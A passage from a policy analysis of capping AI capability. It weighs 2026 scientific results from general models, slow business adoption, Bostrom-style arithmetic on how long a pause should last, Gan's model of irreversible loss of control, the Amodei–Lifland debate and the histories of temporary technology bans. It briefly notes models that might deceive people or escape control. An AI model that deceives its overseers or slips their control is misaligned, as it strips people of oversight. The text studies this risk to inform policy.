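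A less famous result from August is better evidence of what general models add. Anthropic asked two versions of Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude found working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies made and tested the designs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs worked, or 27 percent, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 percent.

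In that project, Claude operated existing specialised design software. Some of the gain from general AI may therefore come from using narrow tools well, and a rule that allowed only narrow tools would prevent that gain.

### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased general model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have fully solved roughly 6 percent of them (own arithmetic).

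By late November, about 42 percent of the 372 main results (about 156) had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) found a lower share for manuscripts, with 162 of the 722 checked in Lean two days after the release. Nobody appears to have published how many of the others an expert has read in full.

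OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). More errors are likely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held. This account comes from the tool's developers.

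A Lean check is very good evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. People who translate theorems into Lean often get them slightly wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians translated the main statements of 50 published papers and reviewed them by hand, and that an AI audit then found mistakes in 11. If OpenAI's translations were equally unreliable, about 34 of the 156 would contain a mistake (own arithmetic), though most could probably be repaired. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

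Mathematicians disagree about the value of the collection. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks it began "a new era", while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more doubtful about OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. He told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

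The best-checked result came from Anthropic six weeks later. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified that the statement and the proof are correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

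Alpöge chose the general approach and credits Claude with the crucial steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A weaker version of the hypothesis had been one of OpenAI's most celebrated results in October, less than seven weeks before the full proof appeared.

So far these theorems have done little for anyone's health or income. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of OpenAI's weaker result as "none". OpenAI has also worked on Yang-Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. The physicist Edward Witten calls that work a "very important milestone" that is unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*,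 argues that the work does not prove what the official prize problem asks for.

Witten also believes that people could have finished the Yang-Mills proof by the 1990s if there had been ten mathematicians like Tadeusz Balaban, whose methods the AI extended. If he is right, general AI contributes partly by supplying a large amount of expert labour. Many copies of a human-level system, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow, could supply that labour too.

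### How much existing AI goes unused

Most American companies use little or no AI. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace it would take almost ten years to reach 80 percent (own arithmetic). It could take less time, because new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar. Large companies also adopt AI sooner than small ones, so the share of workers affected may be higher than the share of companies.

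Companies that adopt AI don't always profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

The gap is clearest in software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

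One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster, everything else stayed at its old speed, and this raised releases by 30 percent. Coding must then have originally taken about 36 percent of the time, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent (own arithmetic). But activity may be a poor measure of progress, since a programmer can easily use AI to write more code than a project needs.

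Supporters of a cap can argue that society would still have many uses to develop for the AI it already has. If businesses need another decade to learn to use current models, society might lose few benefits in the first years of a cap.

Slow adoption can hide part of the loss from a cap without reducing it. Suppose a stronger AI would take ten years to spread through the economy at a steady rate. During a two-year cap, people would miss only a fifth of the benefits of one year of full use. But each later stage of adoption would also come two years late, so the total loss would eventually equal the benefits of two years of full use (own arithmetic).

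Unused capability means a cap forgoes less benefit if businesses are already absorbing new technology as fast as they can. They couldn't adopt a stronger system right away, so delaying it for a few years would change little. The download figures fit this explanation, since people have only so much time to try new software, however good the AI that wrote it.

Companies may instead get little from AI because today's models still make too many mistakes to handle a whole job. If so, better models would release much of the unused value. Freezing AI at its present level would forgo that value, but a cap that lets general models improve until they are about as reliable as people would forgo much less of it.

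The scientific results of 2026 support the same conclusion. A law that protected only narrow tools would keep AlphaFold and the programs behind rentosertib, but it could forbid the general models that designed the binders and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Specialised systems may catch up in some of these fields. As of October, a prover built by the company Axiom Math had completed Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in the *Annals* collection, while the best entry that named a general model had completed 34. But those theorems already had human proofs, and most of the year's new proofs came from general models. If that continues, the benefits lost under a narrow-only rule would grow each year, while those lost under a cap at human level would become as large only once the best results came from systems above that level.

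## How much safety a year of delay must buy

Supporters of a cap accept losing some benefits in exchange for safety. Bostrom's timing formula can show how much safety each year of delay must add to be worthwhile for people now alive, and when further delay stops being worthwhile for them.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that a launch today would carry a risk p, and that safety work shrinks this risk at a rate r. If the launch comes a year later, a share m₀ of people die in the meantime, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of living another 1,400 years. In return, the launch risk falls by roughly r × p for everyone else. Waiting pays as long as

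r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁,

where the small term m₁ stands for the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait.

At a launch risk of 20 percent, another year of delay has to lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be justified. At 50 percent, it has to lower the risk by 1.2 points, because half of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. Both figures use Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At the actual rate of 0.76 percent, a reduction of half a point is enough to justify a year's delay when the launch risk is 20 percent (own arithmetic).

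Solving for p gives the stopping risk, the level at which people should stop waiting and launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table shows the stopping risk in percent (own arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | With the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 37 | 39 |
| 10% | 19 | 15 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The formula does not include the starting risk, which affects only how long people have to wait before the risk has fallen far enough. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives 97 percent, the same break-even risk as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

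Under this rule, the slower safety work progresses, the higher the acceptable risk. If safety work lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, someone who cares only about their own remaining years should launch at a 69 percent risk, since they would probably die before it fell much further. Many people will find that a good reason to doubt the rule, but it follows from counting only people alive today and not discounting their future years.

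The rule also explains why the best pause in Bostrom's multiphase model tends to end when research slows. While safety work cuts the risk by 25 percent a year, the stopping risk is about 8 percent, so a system with a 26 percent risk is worth delaying. Once the yearly cut falls to 5 percent, the stopping risk rises to 32 percent and the same system is worth launching (own arithmetic). A planner who is too pessimistic about future research will therefore launch too early.

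### The rule when future people count

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom also cites, asks the same question for humanity as a whole. Only survival matters in that model, and a safe launch ends all other dangers. Waiting pays as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the background rate of existential risk, meaning the yearly chance that something else ends humanity's future. If b is that background rate, the stopping risk is

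p = b / (b + r).

This is Bostrom's rule with b in place of m₀ and m₁ set to zero. The two rules differ only in the danger people face while they wait. Bostrom's rule uses an individual's chance of dying, which he puts at 2.5 percent a year, while this one uses humanity's chance of extinction or permanent collapse, which might be 0.1 percent a year.

At a background rate of 0.1 percent, the stopping risk is 9 percent if safety improves by 1 percent a year, 0.9 percent if it improves by 10 percent, and 0.1 percent if it improves by 50 percent. The two rules differ most when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, launch would be immediate under Bostrom's rule but would come after about 170 years under the impersonal rule (own arithmetic).

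Nobody knows the background rate, and the stopping risk depends heavily on it. If the rate were 1 percent a year, the stopping risk for 10 percent progress would rise from 0.9 to 8.7 percent. A government that cared only about its own survival, and thought it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would also launch at 8.7 percent. If the background risk to humanity were 0.1 percent a year, that launch would come about 21 years too early for everyone else (own arithmetic).

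### How medicine under a cap changes the wait

Medicine would keep improving under a cap, and people can accept a longer wait if they are less likely to die during it. Suppose narrow tools and ordinary research raised average remaining life from 40 to 60 years. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the stopping risk would fall from 19 to 13 percent, and people should wait about three years longer (own arithmetic).

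Much smaller medical advances could have a similar effect on timing. Someone who hopes to see a launch in ten years has to survive until then, so the death rate over those years matters more to them than their life expectancy. Halving the death rate at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy, but halving it in Bostrom's model lowers the stopping risk to 10 percent (own arithmetic).

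Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. People would then be less likely to die during those 50 years than they now are in ten. If slowing decline by 90 percent means cutting the death rate by 90 percent, his formula gives a best delay of about 53 years when the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, but only 32 years when it falls by 10 percent a year (own arithmetic).

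He also tests what happens if the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes available. At a 3 percent discount rate, the best pauses get longer, "but not dramatically so". One reason is that, in his model, most of the safety gains come near the start of the pause. The other is that people who discount at 3 percent will wait only so long for a better life. If life after launch is twice as good and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the drop in deaths lowers the stopping risk from 25 to 11 percent at that discount rate. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the stopping risk falls to about 6.5 percent. People who cared only about life-years and did not discount them would have no reason to launch until the risk stopped falling (own arithmetic).

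Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise, because near-AGI systems could spread bioweapons, control swarms of drones or help to start a major war. He models a doubling of the death rate, which shortens the best pauses modestly and, in the simple formula, raises the stopping risk from 19 to 32 percent. Doubling the death rate he assumes would add 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the current number from all causes (own arithmetic), so only a very large disaster would shorten the wait by much.

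A critic in the LessWrong discussion complained that Bostrom shows how much a medical breakthrough would matter but never asks how likely one is. The critic argued that Bostrom's main tables treat the chance of radical life extension without superhuman AI as close to zero. Another commenter defended Bostrom by pointing to the tables on falling mortality.

The critic is right that these tables do not answer the objection, since they show only what follows if the breakthrough happens. Even a modest chance of a breakthrough changes the choice between now and never. If one in five people now alive would live to see ordinary medicine stop ageing, average remaining life without superhuman AI would be 312 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would drop from 97 to 78 percent (own arithmetic). Bostrom explains why he expects no quick breakthrough. The slow pace of clinical trials supports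 him for the next decade or so, but much less over the 40 years an average person has left.

### What a year of learning first could achieve

All of these results depend on r, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In a paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks what a regulator can promise without that measurement.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as people irreversibly losing control of AI.

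Under a policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the leading laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, while its AI gets no more capable. That year works much like a temporary cap. The laboratory then follows the full-speed path one year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, it needs only an eighth of its computers for this instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety.

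Gan finds that research productivity must be at least 69 percent of the central estimate for this policy to keep the danger below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Gan calls this minimum the productivity bound. The policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is at the bound, and a 2 percent chance if it is at the central estimate. If productivity might be below 57 percent of the central estimate, no policy can guarantee both this limit on danger and a delay of at most a year.

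In exchange for this safety, customers receive no AI services until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. If regulators could rule out any productivity below the central estimate, a shorter learning period of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

These figures for lost services do not count patients who die because a treatment came a year late, or the people a catastrophe would harm. Gan also does not reduce the value of services for the chance that a catastrophe ends them. If customers kept their services only when humanity kept control, full speed would deliver roughly 25 percent of the promised five-year value, and learning first would deliver about 80 percent (0.92 × 87, own arithmetic).

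The inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supplied the 18 months and the 75 percent, and also guessed that strict outside assessment would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that assessment regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the same result, a month of ordinary safety work must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, or about 64 percent a year (own arithmetic). The central estimate is therefore the group's guess in another form, not independent evidence for it.

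If launch risk started at 75 percent and really fell by 64 percent a year, Bostrom's stopping risk would be about 2 percent, and people now alive should wait about 3.4 years. But a one-year delay could reduce risk far less than Gan assumes and still be worthwhile. From 75 percent, it would have to cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to raise life expectancy (own arithmetic).

Gan's results depend more on whether lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If they apply fully, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the research computers moved to safety work, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. No later pause does better, even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. If research speeds up that much and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a 27 percent risk. Bostrom's advice to hurry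 to AGI and pause there therefore holds only if early lessons go out of date and there is a burst of progress at the end.

### The argument for an extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei argued that early lessons from studying AI had become valuable. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or seriously deceive people, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

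Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants them to use the time to run their laboratories more carefully, learn what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

He gives no figure for the reduction, but the stopping rule shows how large it has to be. If the launch risk starts at 10 percent, a two-year delay must lower it to about 5.5 percent to be worthwhile for people now alive. At the actual death rate, lowering it to 8.8 percent is enough (own arithmetic). A delay that "greatly" reduced the risk would easily meet the 8.8 percent threshold and probably the 5.5 percent one.

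Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risks that far would take many years. He does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research, and calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous".

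Some of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. At the pace in Gan's central estimate, two years of safety work would cut a 75 percent risk to about 16 percent, and nearly five years would cut it to 1 percent (calculated here with Gan's formula, ignoring the danger from models already in use). Getting to 16 percent would count as a great reduction, and 1 percent would count as a very small risk. Someone who wants the risk cut to 1 percent for the sake of future people should side with Lifland even if Amodei is right about how much a year can achieve.

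Developers could begin to measure how quickly safety methods go out of date by testing each one, unadjusted, on the next model. If methods developed on one generation keep catching dangerous behaviour in the next, the early years of a cap would provide lasting protection. If they mostly fail, those years would add little safety unless the cap allowed research on models close to the forbidden level.

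## Temporary technology bans that lasted and ones that ended

Bostrom's and Binder's stopping rules assume that people will launch superhuman AI once further waiting is no longer worthwhile. An entrenched cap would stay in force beyond that point, and the best available evidence on how likely that is comes from past bans on other technologies. Some lasted for decades after their stated end date had passed or their stated reason no longer applied, and others ended within a few years. The seven cases here are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the share that lasted is not a reliable estimate of the odds that an AI cap would last.

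### Switzerland's five-year ban on modified crops

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a ban on growing genetically modified crops. The ban went into the constitution with an end date of 27 November 2010, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. In July 2009 the government proposed extending the ban by three years to gain time to "develop scientific principles", in the words of the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009).

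In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetically modified plants. But parliament extended the ban again that December, and once more a few years later.

Parliament extended the ban a fourth time, to the end of 2025, and *Gene Technology Act* reports that the government had until mid-2024 to propose how newer breeding methods could be approved according to their risk. The government missed that deadline, and in September 2024 it was still planning to send Parliament a bill in early 2026, according to Swissinfo. The unfinished law became the reason for a fifth extension, because the ban would otherwise have expired before any new rules existed. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that a parliamentary committee suggested two more years, but the government argued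 for five. The lower house backed the five-year extension by 153 votes to 42.

Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops now runs until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety (SECB). The ban was originally set for five years but will have lasted 25 by then, and Parliament had a new reason for it at each renewal.

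Switzerland's long ban is limited in scope. It doesn't apply to field trials or to imported food and animal feed, and the country has authorised one modified soya and three kinds of modified maize for sale. Researchers have been able to keep learning during the ban, but their findings have not ended it.

### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

In 1976 California stopped issuing permits for new nuclear plants. Under the statute, which LegalFix reproduces, permits can resume only after a state commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. Plants already under way were exempt.

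Fifty years later, the commission has never made that finding. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, on the grounds that states may judge the economics of nuclear power and that plants without a disposal site could bring unknown costs. It also reports that federal law required Washington to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site but withdrew the money in 2011 because Nevada objected, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. California's ban therefore depended on a project that politicians in Washington and Nevada controlled.

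The ban on new nuclear plants also made it harder to find out whether lifting it would be worthwhile. The legislator Lisa Calderon complained that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity system because such plants were illegal. Her bill to correct this became law on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026), it orders a study of advanced nuclear power by January 2028 but leaves the ban in place.

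California may have lost little by banning new nuclear plants. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, as saying that no Californian power company has had "the slightest interest" in building another at present costs. Cavanagh is hardly neutral, but companies in states without a ban have built very few reactors either. The two newest, in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice their budget.

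### A budget clause that Congress renews every year

Since December 2015, Congress has prevented American trials of heritable embryo editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants would inherit. Chinese researchers had reported the first edits to human embryos earlier that year. Congress didn't make the trials a crime, but it barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear them, from spending money to acknowledge applications. Section 734 of *H. R. 5371*, the spending law for 2026, requires the FDA to treat any application as not received.

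The clause expires with the budget each September, and Congress has renewed it every time. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spending bill for 2027 includes it again. That bill passed on 4 June 2026.

The ban on editing embryos expires every year, but renewing it takes no effort because it is part of a bill that Congress must pass to keep agencies open. To remove it, a politician would have to argue in public for editing embryos.

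The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation, in which doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's so that her child does not inherit a serious disease. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. American families at risk of the same diseases cannot get it in the United States. Because the FDA can't accept an application, researchers cannot submit the safety evidence that might persuade Congress to lift the ban.

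### Fifty-three years without supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. It wanted to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like cracks these aircraft make. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency never objected to speed itself, but researchers could not yet say how loud a boom people would accept, and the technology for monitoring booms was poor. The agency thought quiet supersonic flight might one day be possible and offered special permits for tests.

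Few Americans in the industry had much to lose from the ban on supersonic flight. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, a campaign against the sonic boom had helped persuade Congress to stop funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The ban mainly hurt the British and French makers of Concorde.

Over the next four decades the FAA asked for information on supersonic aircraft, proposed noise limits for them around airports, withdrew the proposal and issued policy statements. None of this changed the ban on flights over land. The ban came under serious pressure only when American companies again had supersonic aircraft to sell. In January 2025 one of them, Boom Supersonic, flew a test plane faster than sound over California without an audible boom on the ground. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban.

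The order gave the agency until 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA published its proposal seven months later, and the ban was still in force in late 2026. The proposed rule would allow any speed as long as the boom's pressure at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before anyone has tested how communities react to the new aircraft.

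If the FAA had limited noise instead of speed in 1973, a company with a quiet supersonic aircraft could have flown it without waiting for a repeal. The agency had a fair excuse, since it didn't know where to set a noise limit. But the rule didn't require it to find one later.

### Three bans that ended

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. The halt they asked for had no fixed end date and would last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them.

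About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued halt on the most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed rules in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. The pause lasted less than two years, so it can't have delayed the insulin by more than that.

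In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, Swiss voters approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear plants. The ban expired on schedule in September 2000. In 2003, 58 percent of voters rejected campaigners' proposal for another ten years.

Switzerland built no new nuclear plants after its ban ended. In 2008 electricity companies applied to build three, but the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Voters then approved an energy law that has banned new plants since 2018, this time with no end date. In August 2025 the government asked Parliament to lift that ban.

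The third ban concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials said the pause would last until they had assessed the risks and written a new policy. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted about half of them. Funding resumed in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department published its review procedure.

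In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government wrote a stricter policy. A pause can therefore end on schedule and still leave researchers unsure whether they can finish a long project.

### What the lasting bans had in common

| Ban | Planned end | Who could lift it | Who lost by it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
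| Swiss modified crops | November 2010 | Parliament, by not renewing it | Few farmers | In force until 2030 |
| California nuclear plants | When a means of waste disposal exists | State commission after federal approval, or the legislature | Few power companies | In force |
| US embryo trials | End of each budget year | Congress, by not renewing it | A small number of families | In the 2026 budget |
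| US supersonic flight over land | None | FAA | Foreign makers, later American ones | In force, repeal proposed |
| Recombinant DNA | When the hazards were understood | Scientists and the NIH | The biologists who proposed it | Ended in 1976 |
| Swiss nuclear plants | September 2000 | Nobody had to act | Electricity companies | Lapsed, new ban since 2018 |
| US gain-of-function funding | When a new policy existed | Health department | 21 projects | Ended in 2017, new pause since 2025 |

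An expiry date seems to help end a ban only when renewal is hard. Two of the four lasting bans had an expiry date and two of the three that ended did not, so the date did not decide the outcome. The two Swiss bans make the best comparison, because voters approved both as constitutional measures with a fixed term. Renewing the nuclear ban required another national vote, which the campaigners for renewal lost. Parliament renewed the crop ban by ordinary legislation.

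Who had to replace the ban also mattered. In the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function cases, a health agency had to write the rules under which research would resume, and funded scientists were waiting for it to finish. California's commission could only wait for the federal government to act. The Swiss government could write replacement rules but missed its deadline, and Parliament gave it more time. The government would have had a stronger reason to finish if the crop ban had lapsed automatically.

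The clearest difference between the bans that ended and those that lasted is how much people wanted the technology. Berg and his colleagues were eager to return to their experiments. Swiss farmers had no comparable need for modified maize, Californian power companies did not want reactors, and the families who might use mitochondrial donation are few. The supersonic ban came under threat once American companies had a product. This pattern is easier to see afterwards than to use for predicting whether a ban will last. A ban can keep an industry too small to lobby against it, so weak demand may be partly a result of the ban.

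Foreign competition had less influence on these bans than one might expect. The Swiss ban lasted even though Spanish farmers grew genetically modified maize throughout it, and British success with mitochondrial donation has not persuaded Congress to lift the American ban. Competition did help the supersonic companies, which argued for repeal partly by appealing to American leadership in aviation. The recombinant DNA pause faced little foreign competition because scientists in other countries largely observed it too.

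### The nuclear bans of sixteen American states

A less selective test is to look at every ban of one kind, such as US state restrictions on new nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, counts eight states with bans or strict conditions, two with partial restrictions, and six that have fully repealed their restrictions since 2016. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts slightly differently and finds that almost half of the states with restrictions have removed them over the past decade. Both groups want the bans gone, but the laws they list are public and easy to check.

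The institute describes most of these laws as temporary safeguards, and many required a permanent waste site before building could start. The country still has no such site, and states that had required one dropped the requirement instead of waiting for a site. The five repealed bans with a clear starting year lasted 26 years in West Virginia, 33 in Wisconsin and Kentucky, 39 in Illinois and 43 in Montana (own arithmetic). New Jersey's ban dated from the 1970s and ended in April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026).

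Most of these bans outlasted the careers of the politicians who wrote them, but then a third or more ended within a ten-year period. The institute attributes this change mainly to rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centres, and to clean energy goals. However, Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reported that the chair of New York's senate energy committee planned to propose a new two-year moratorium.

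The sixteen states are also fewer independent cases than they seem, because they were all waiting for the same waste site and the same rise in demand reached many of them at once. The list can show how long a ban tends to last when its condition goes unmet, but it may omit bans that ended quietly because their conditions were soon met.

### The cost of Golden Rice's delay

Nobody appears to have counted the lives lost to any of the seven bans. Economists have estimated the deaths from two other policies, a slow approval and a permanent phase-out. Neither was a temporary cap, but the estimates show how much harm withholding a technology can do and how much that harm depends on what would have happened otherwise.

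Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In a 2014 paper, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because it had not approved the rice. The figure includes years lost to early death and years lived with blindness and other disabilities.

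Wesseler and Zilberman reasoned that if Golden Rice was available and would prevent so much ill health, a government that held it back must have seen some cost large enough to outweigh the benefit. They modelled approval as an irreversible decision under uncertainty, in which waiting has some value because new information may arrive. They calculated that the perceived cost must have been at least $199 million a year to explain the delay. That is about $1,400 for each life-year lost (own arithmetic). They took the perceived cost as a measure of how powerful the opponents of Golden Rice were.

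The weak point in this argument is the assumption that India had a finished product to approve. The original golden rice of 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not publish a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that one important line produced stunted plants because the inserted genes had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that such problems delayed the rice more than activists did.

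If the rice would have needed five of those ten years anyway, the loss due to slow approval falls by at least half (own arithmetic). But opposition and regulation may also have slowed the breeding itself, for instance by making field trials harder. If so, part of the loss from the technical delay should be attributed to them too. The 1.4 million is best read as the total loss from not having Golden Rice, with regulators and campaigners responsible for an unknown share.

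### The deaths from Germany's nuclear phase-out

The German estimate is based on firmer data because the reactors already existed. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the government shut down the country's oldest reactors for what it called a three-month moratorium, and none of them restarted. That summer Parliament made the closures permanent and set closing dates for the remaining plants. The last three closed in April 2023.

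Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning program on hourly records of German power plants to predict how much each plant would generate in given conditions. They used it to simulate a Germany in which the reactors had kept running, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how much extra air pollution people had breathed in and how many had died from it.

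Their 2019 working paper estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year and cost $12 billion a year in total, more than 70 percent of it from those deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even €3 billion a year is a lot to pay to avoid accidents. To justify it, the closures would have to prevent at least a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing €300 billion (own arithmetic).

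The main doubt is whether Germany would otherwise have been the same without the phase-out. The simulation adds the reactors back but keeps the wind and solar power that Germany actually built. If closing the reactors led politicians to support renewables more strongly, some of that clean electricity should count as a benefit of the phase-out. The government could also have closed coal plants first, so the deaths resulted from the order of closures as well as the decision to give up nuclear power. The death toll also depends on medical studies of the harm from small increases in pollution, and these studies are much less precise than the hourly plant records.

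## Whether a cap on AI would be lifted

The bans that lasted for decades mostly held back things that few people wanted, whereas companies and governments badly want stronger AI. Still, Bostrom warns that a brief pause could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) put the chance of a long restriction between 10 and 50 percent. He meant legal limits with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. The range is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it includes restrictions that would eventually end.

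Barnett describes three ways a cap on AI could stay in place. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did with its reactors after Fukushima. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone can meet them. He points out that American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, although building new plants is legal.

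### Why officials might keep waiting

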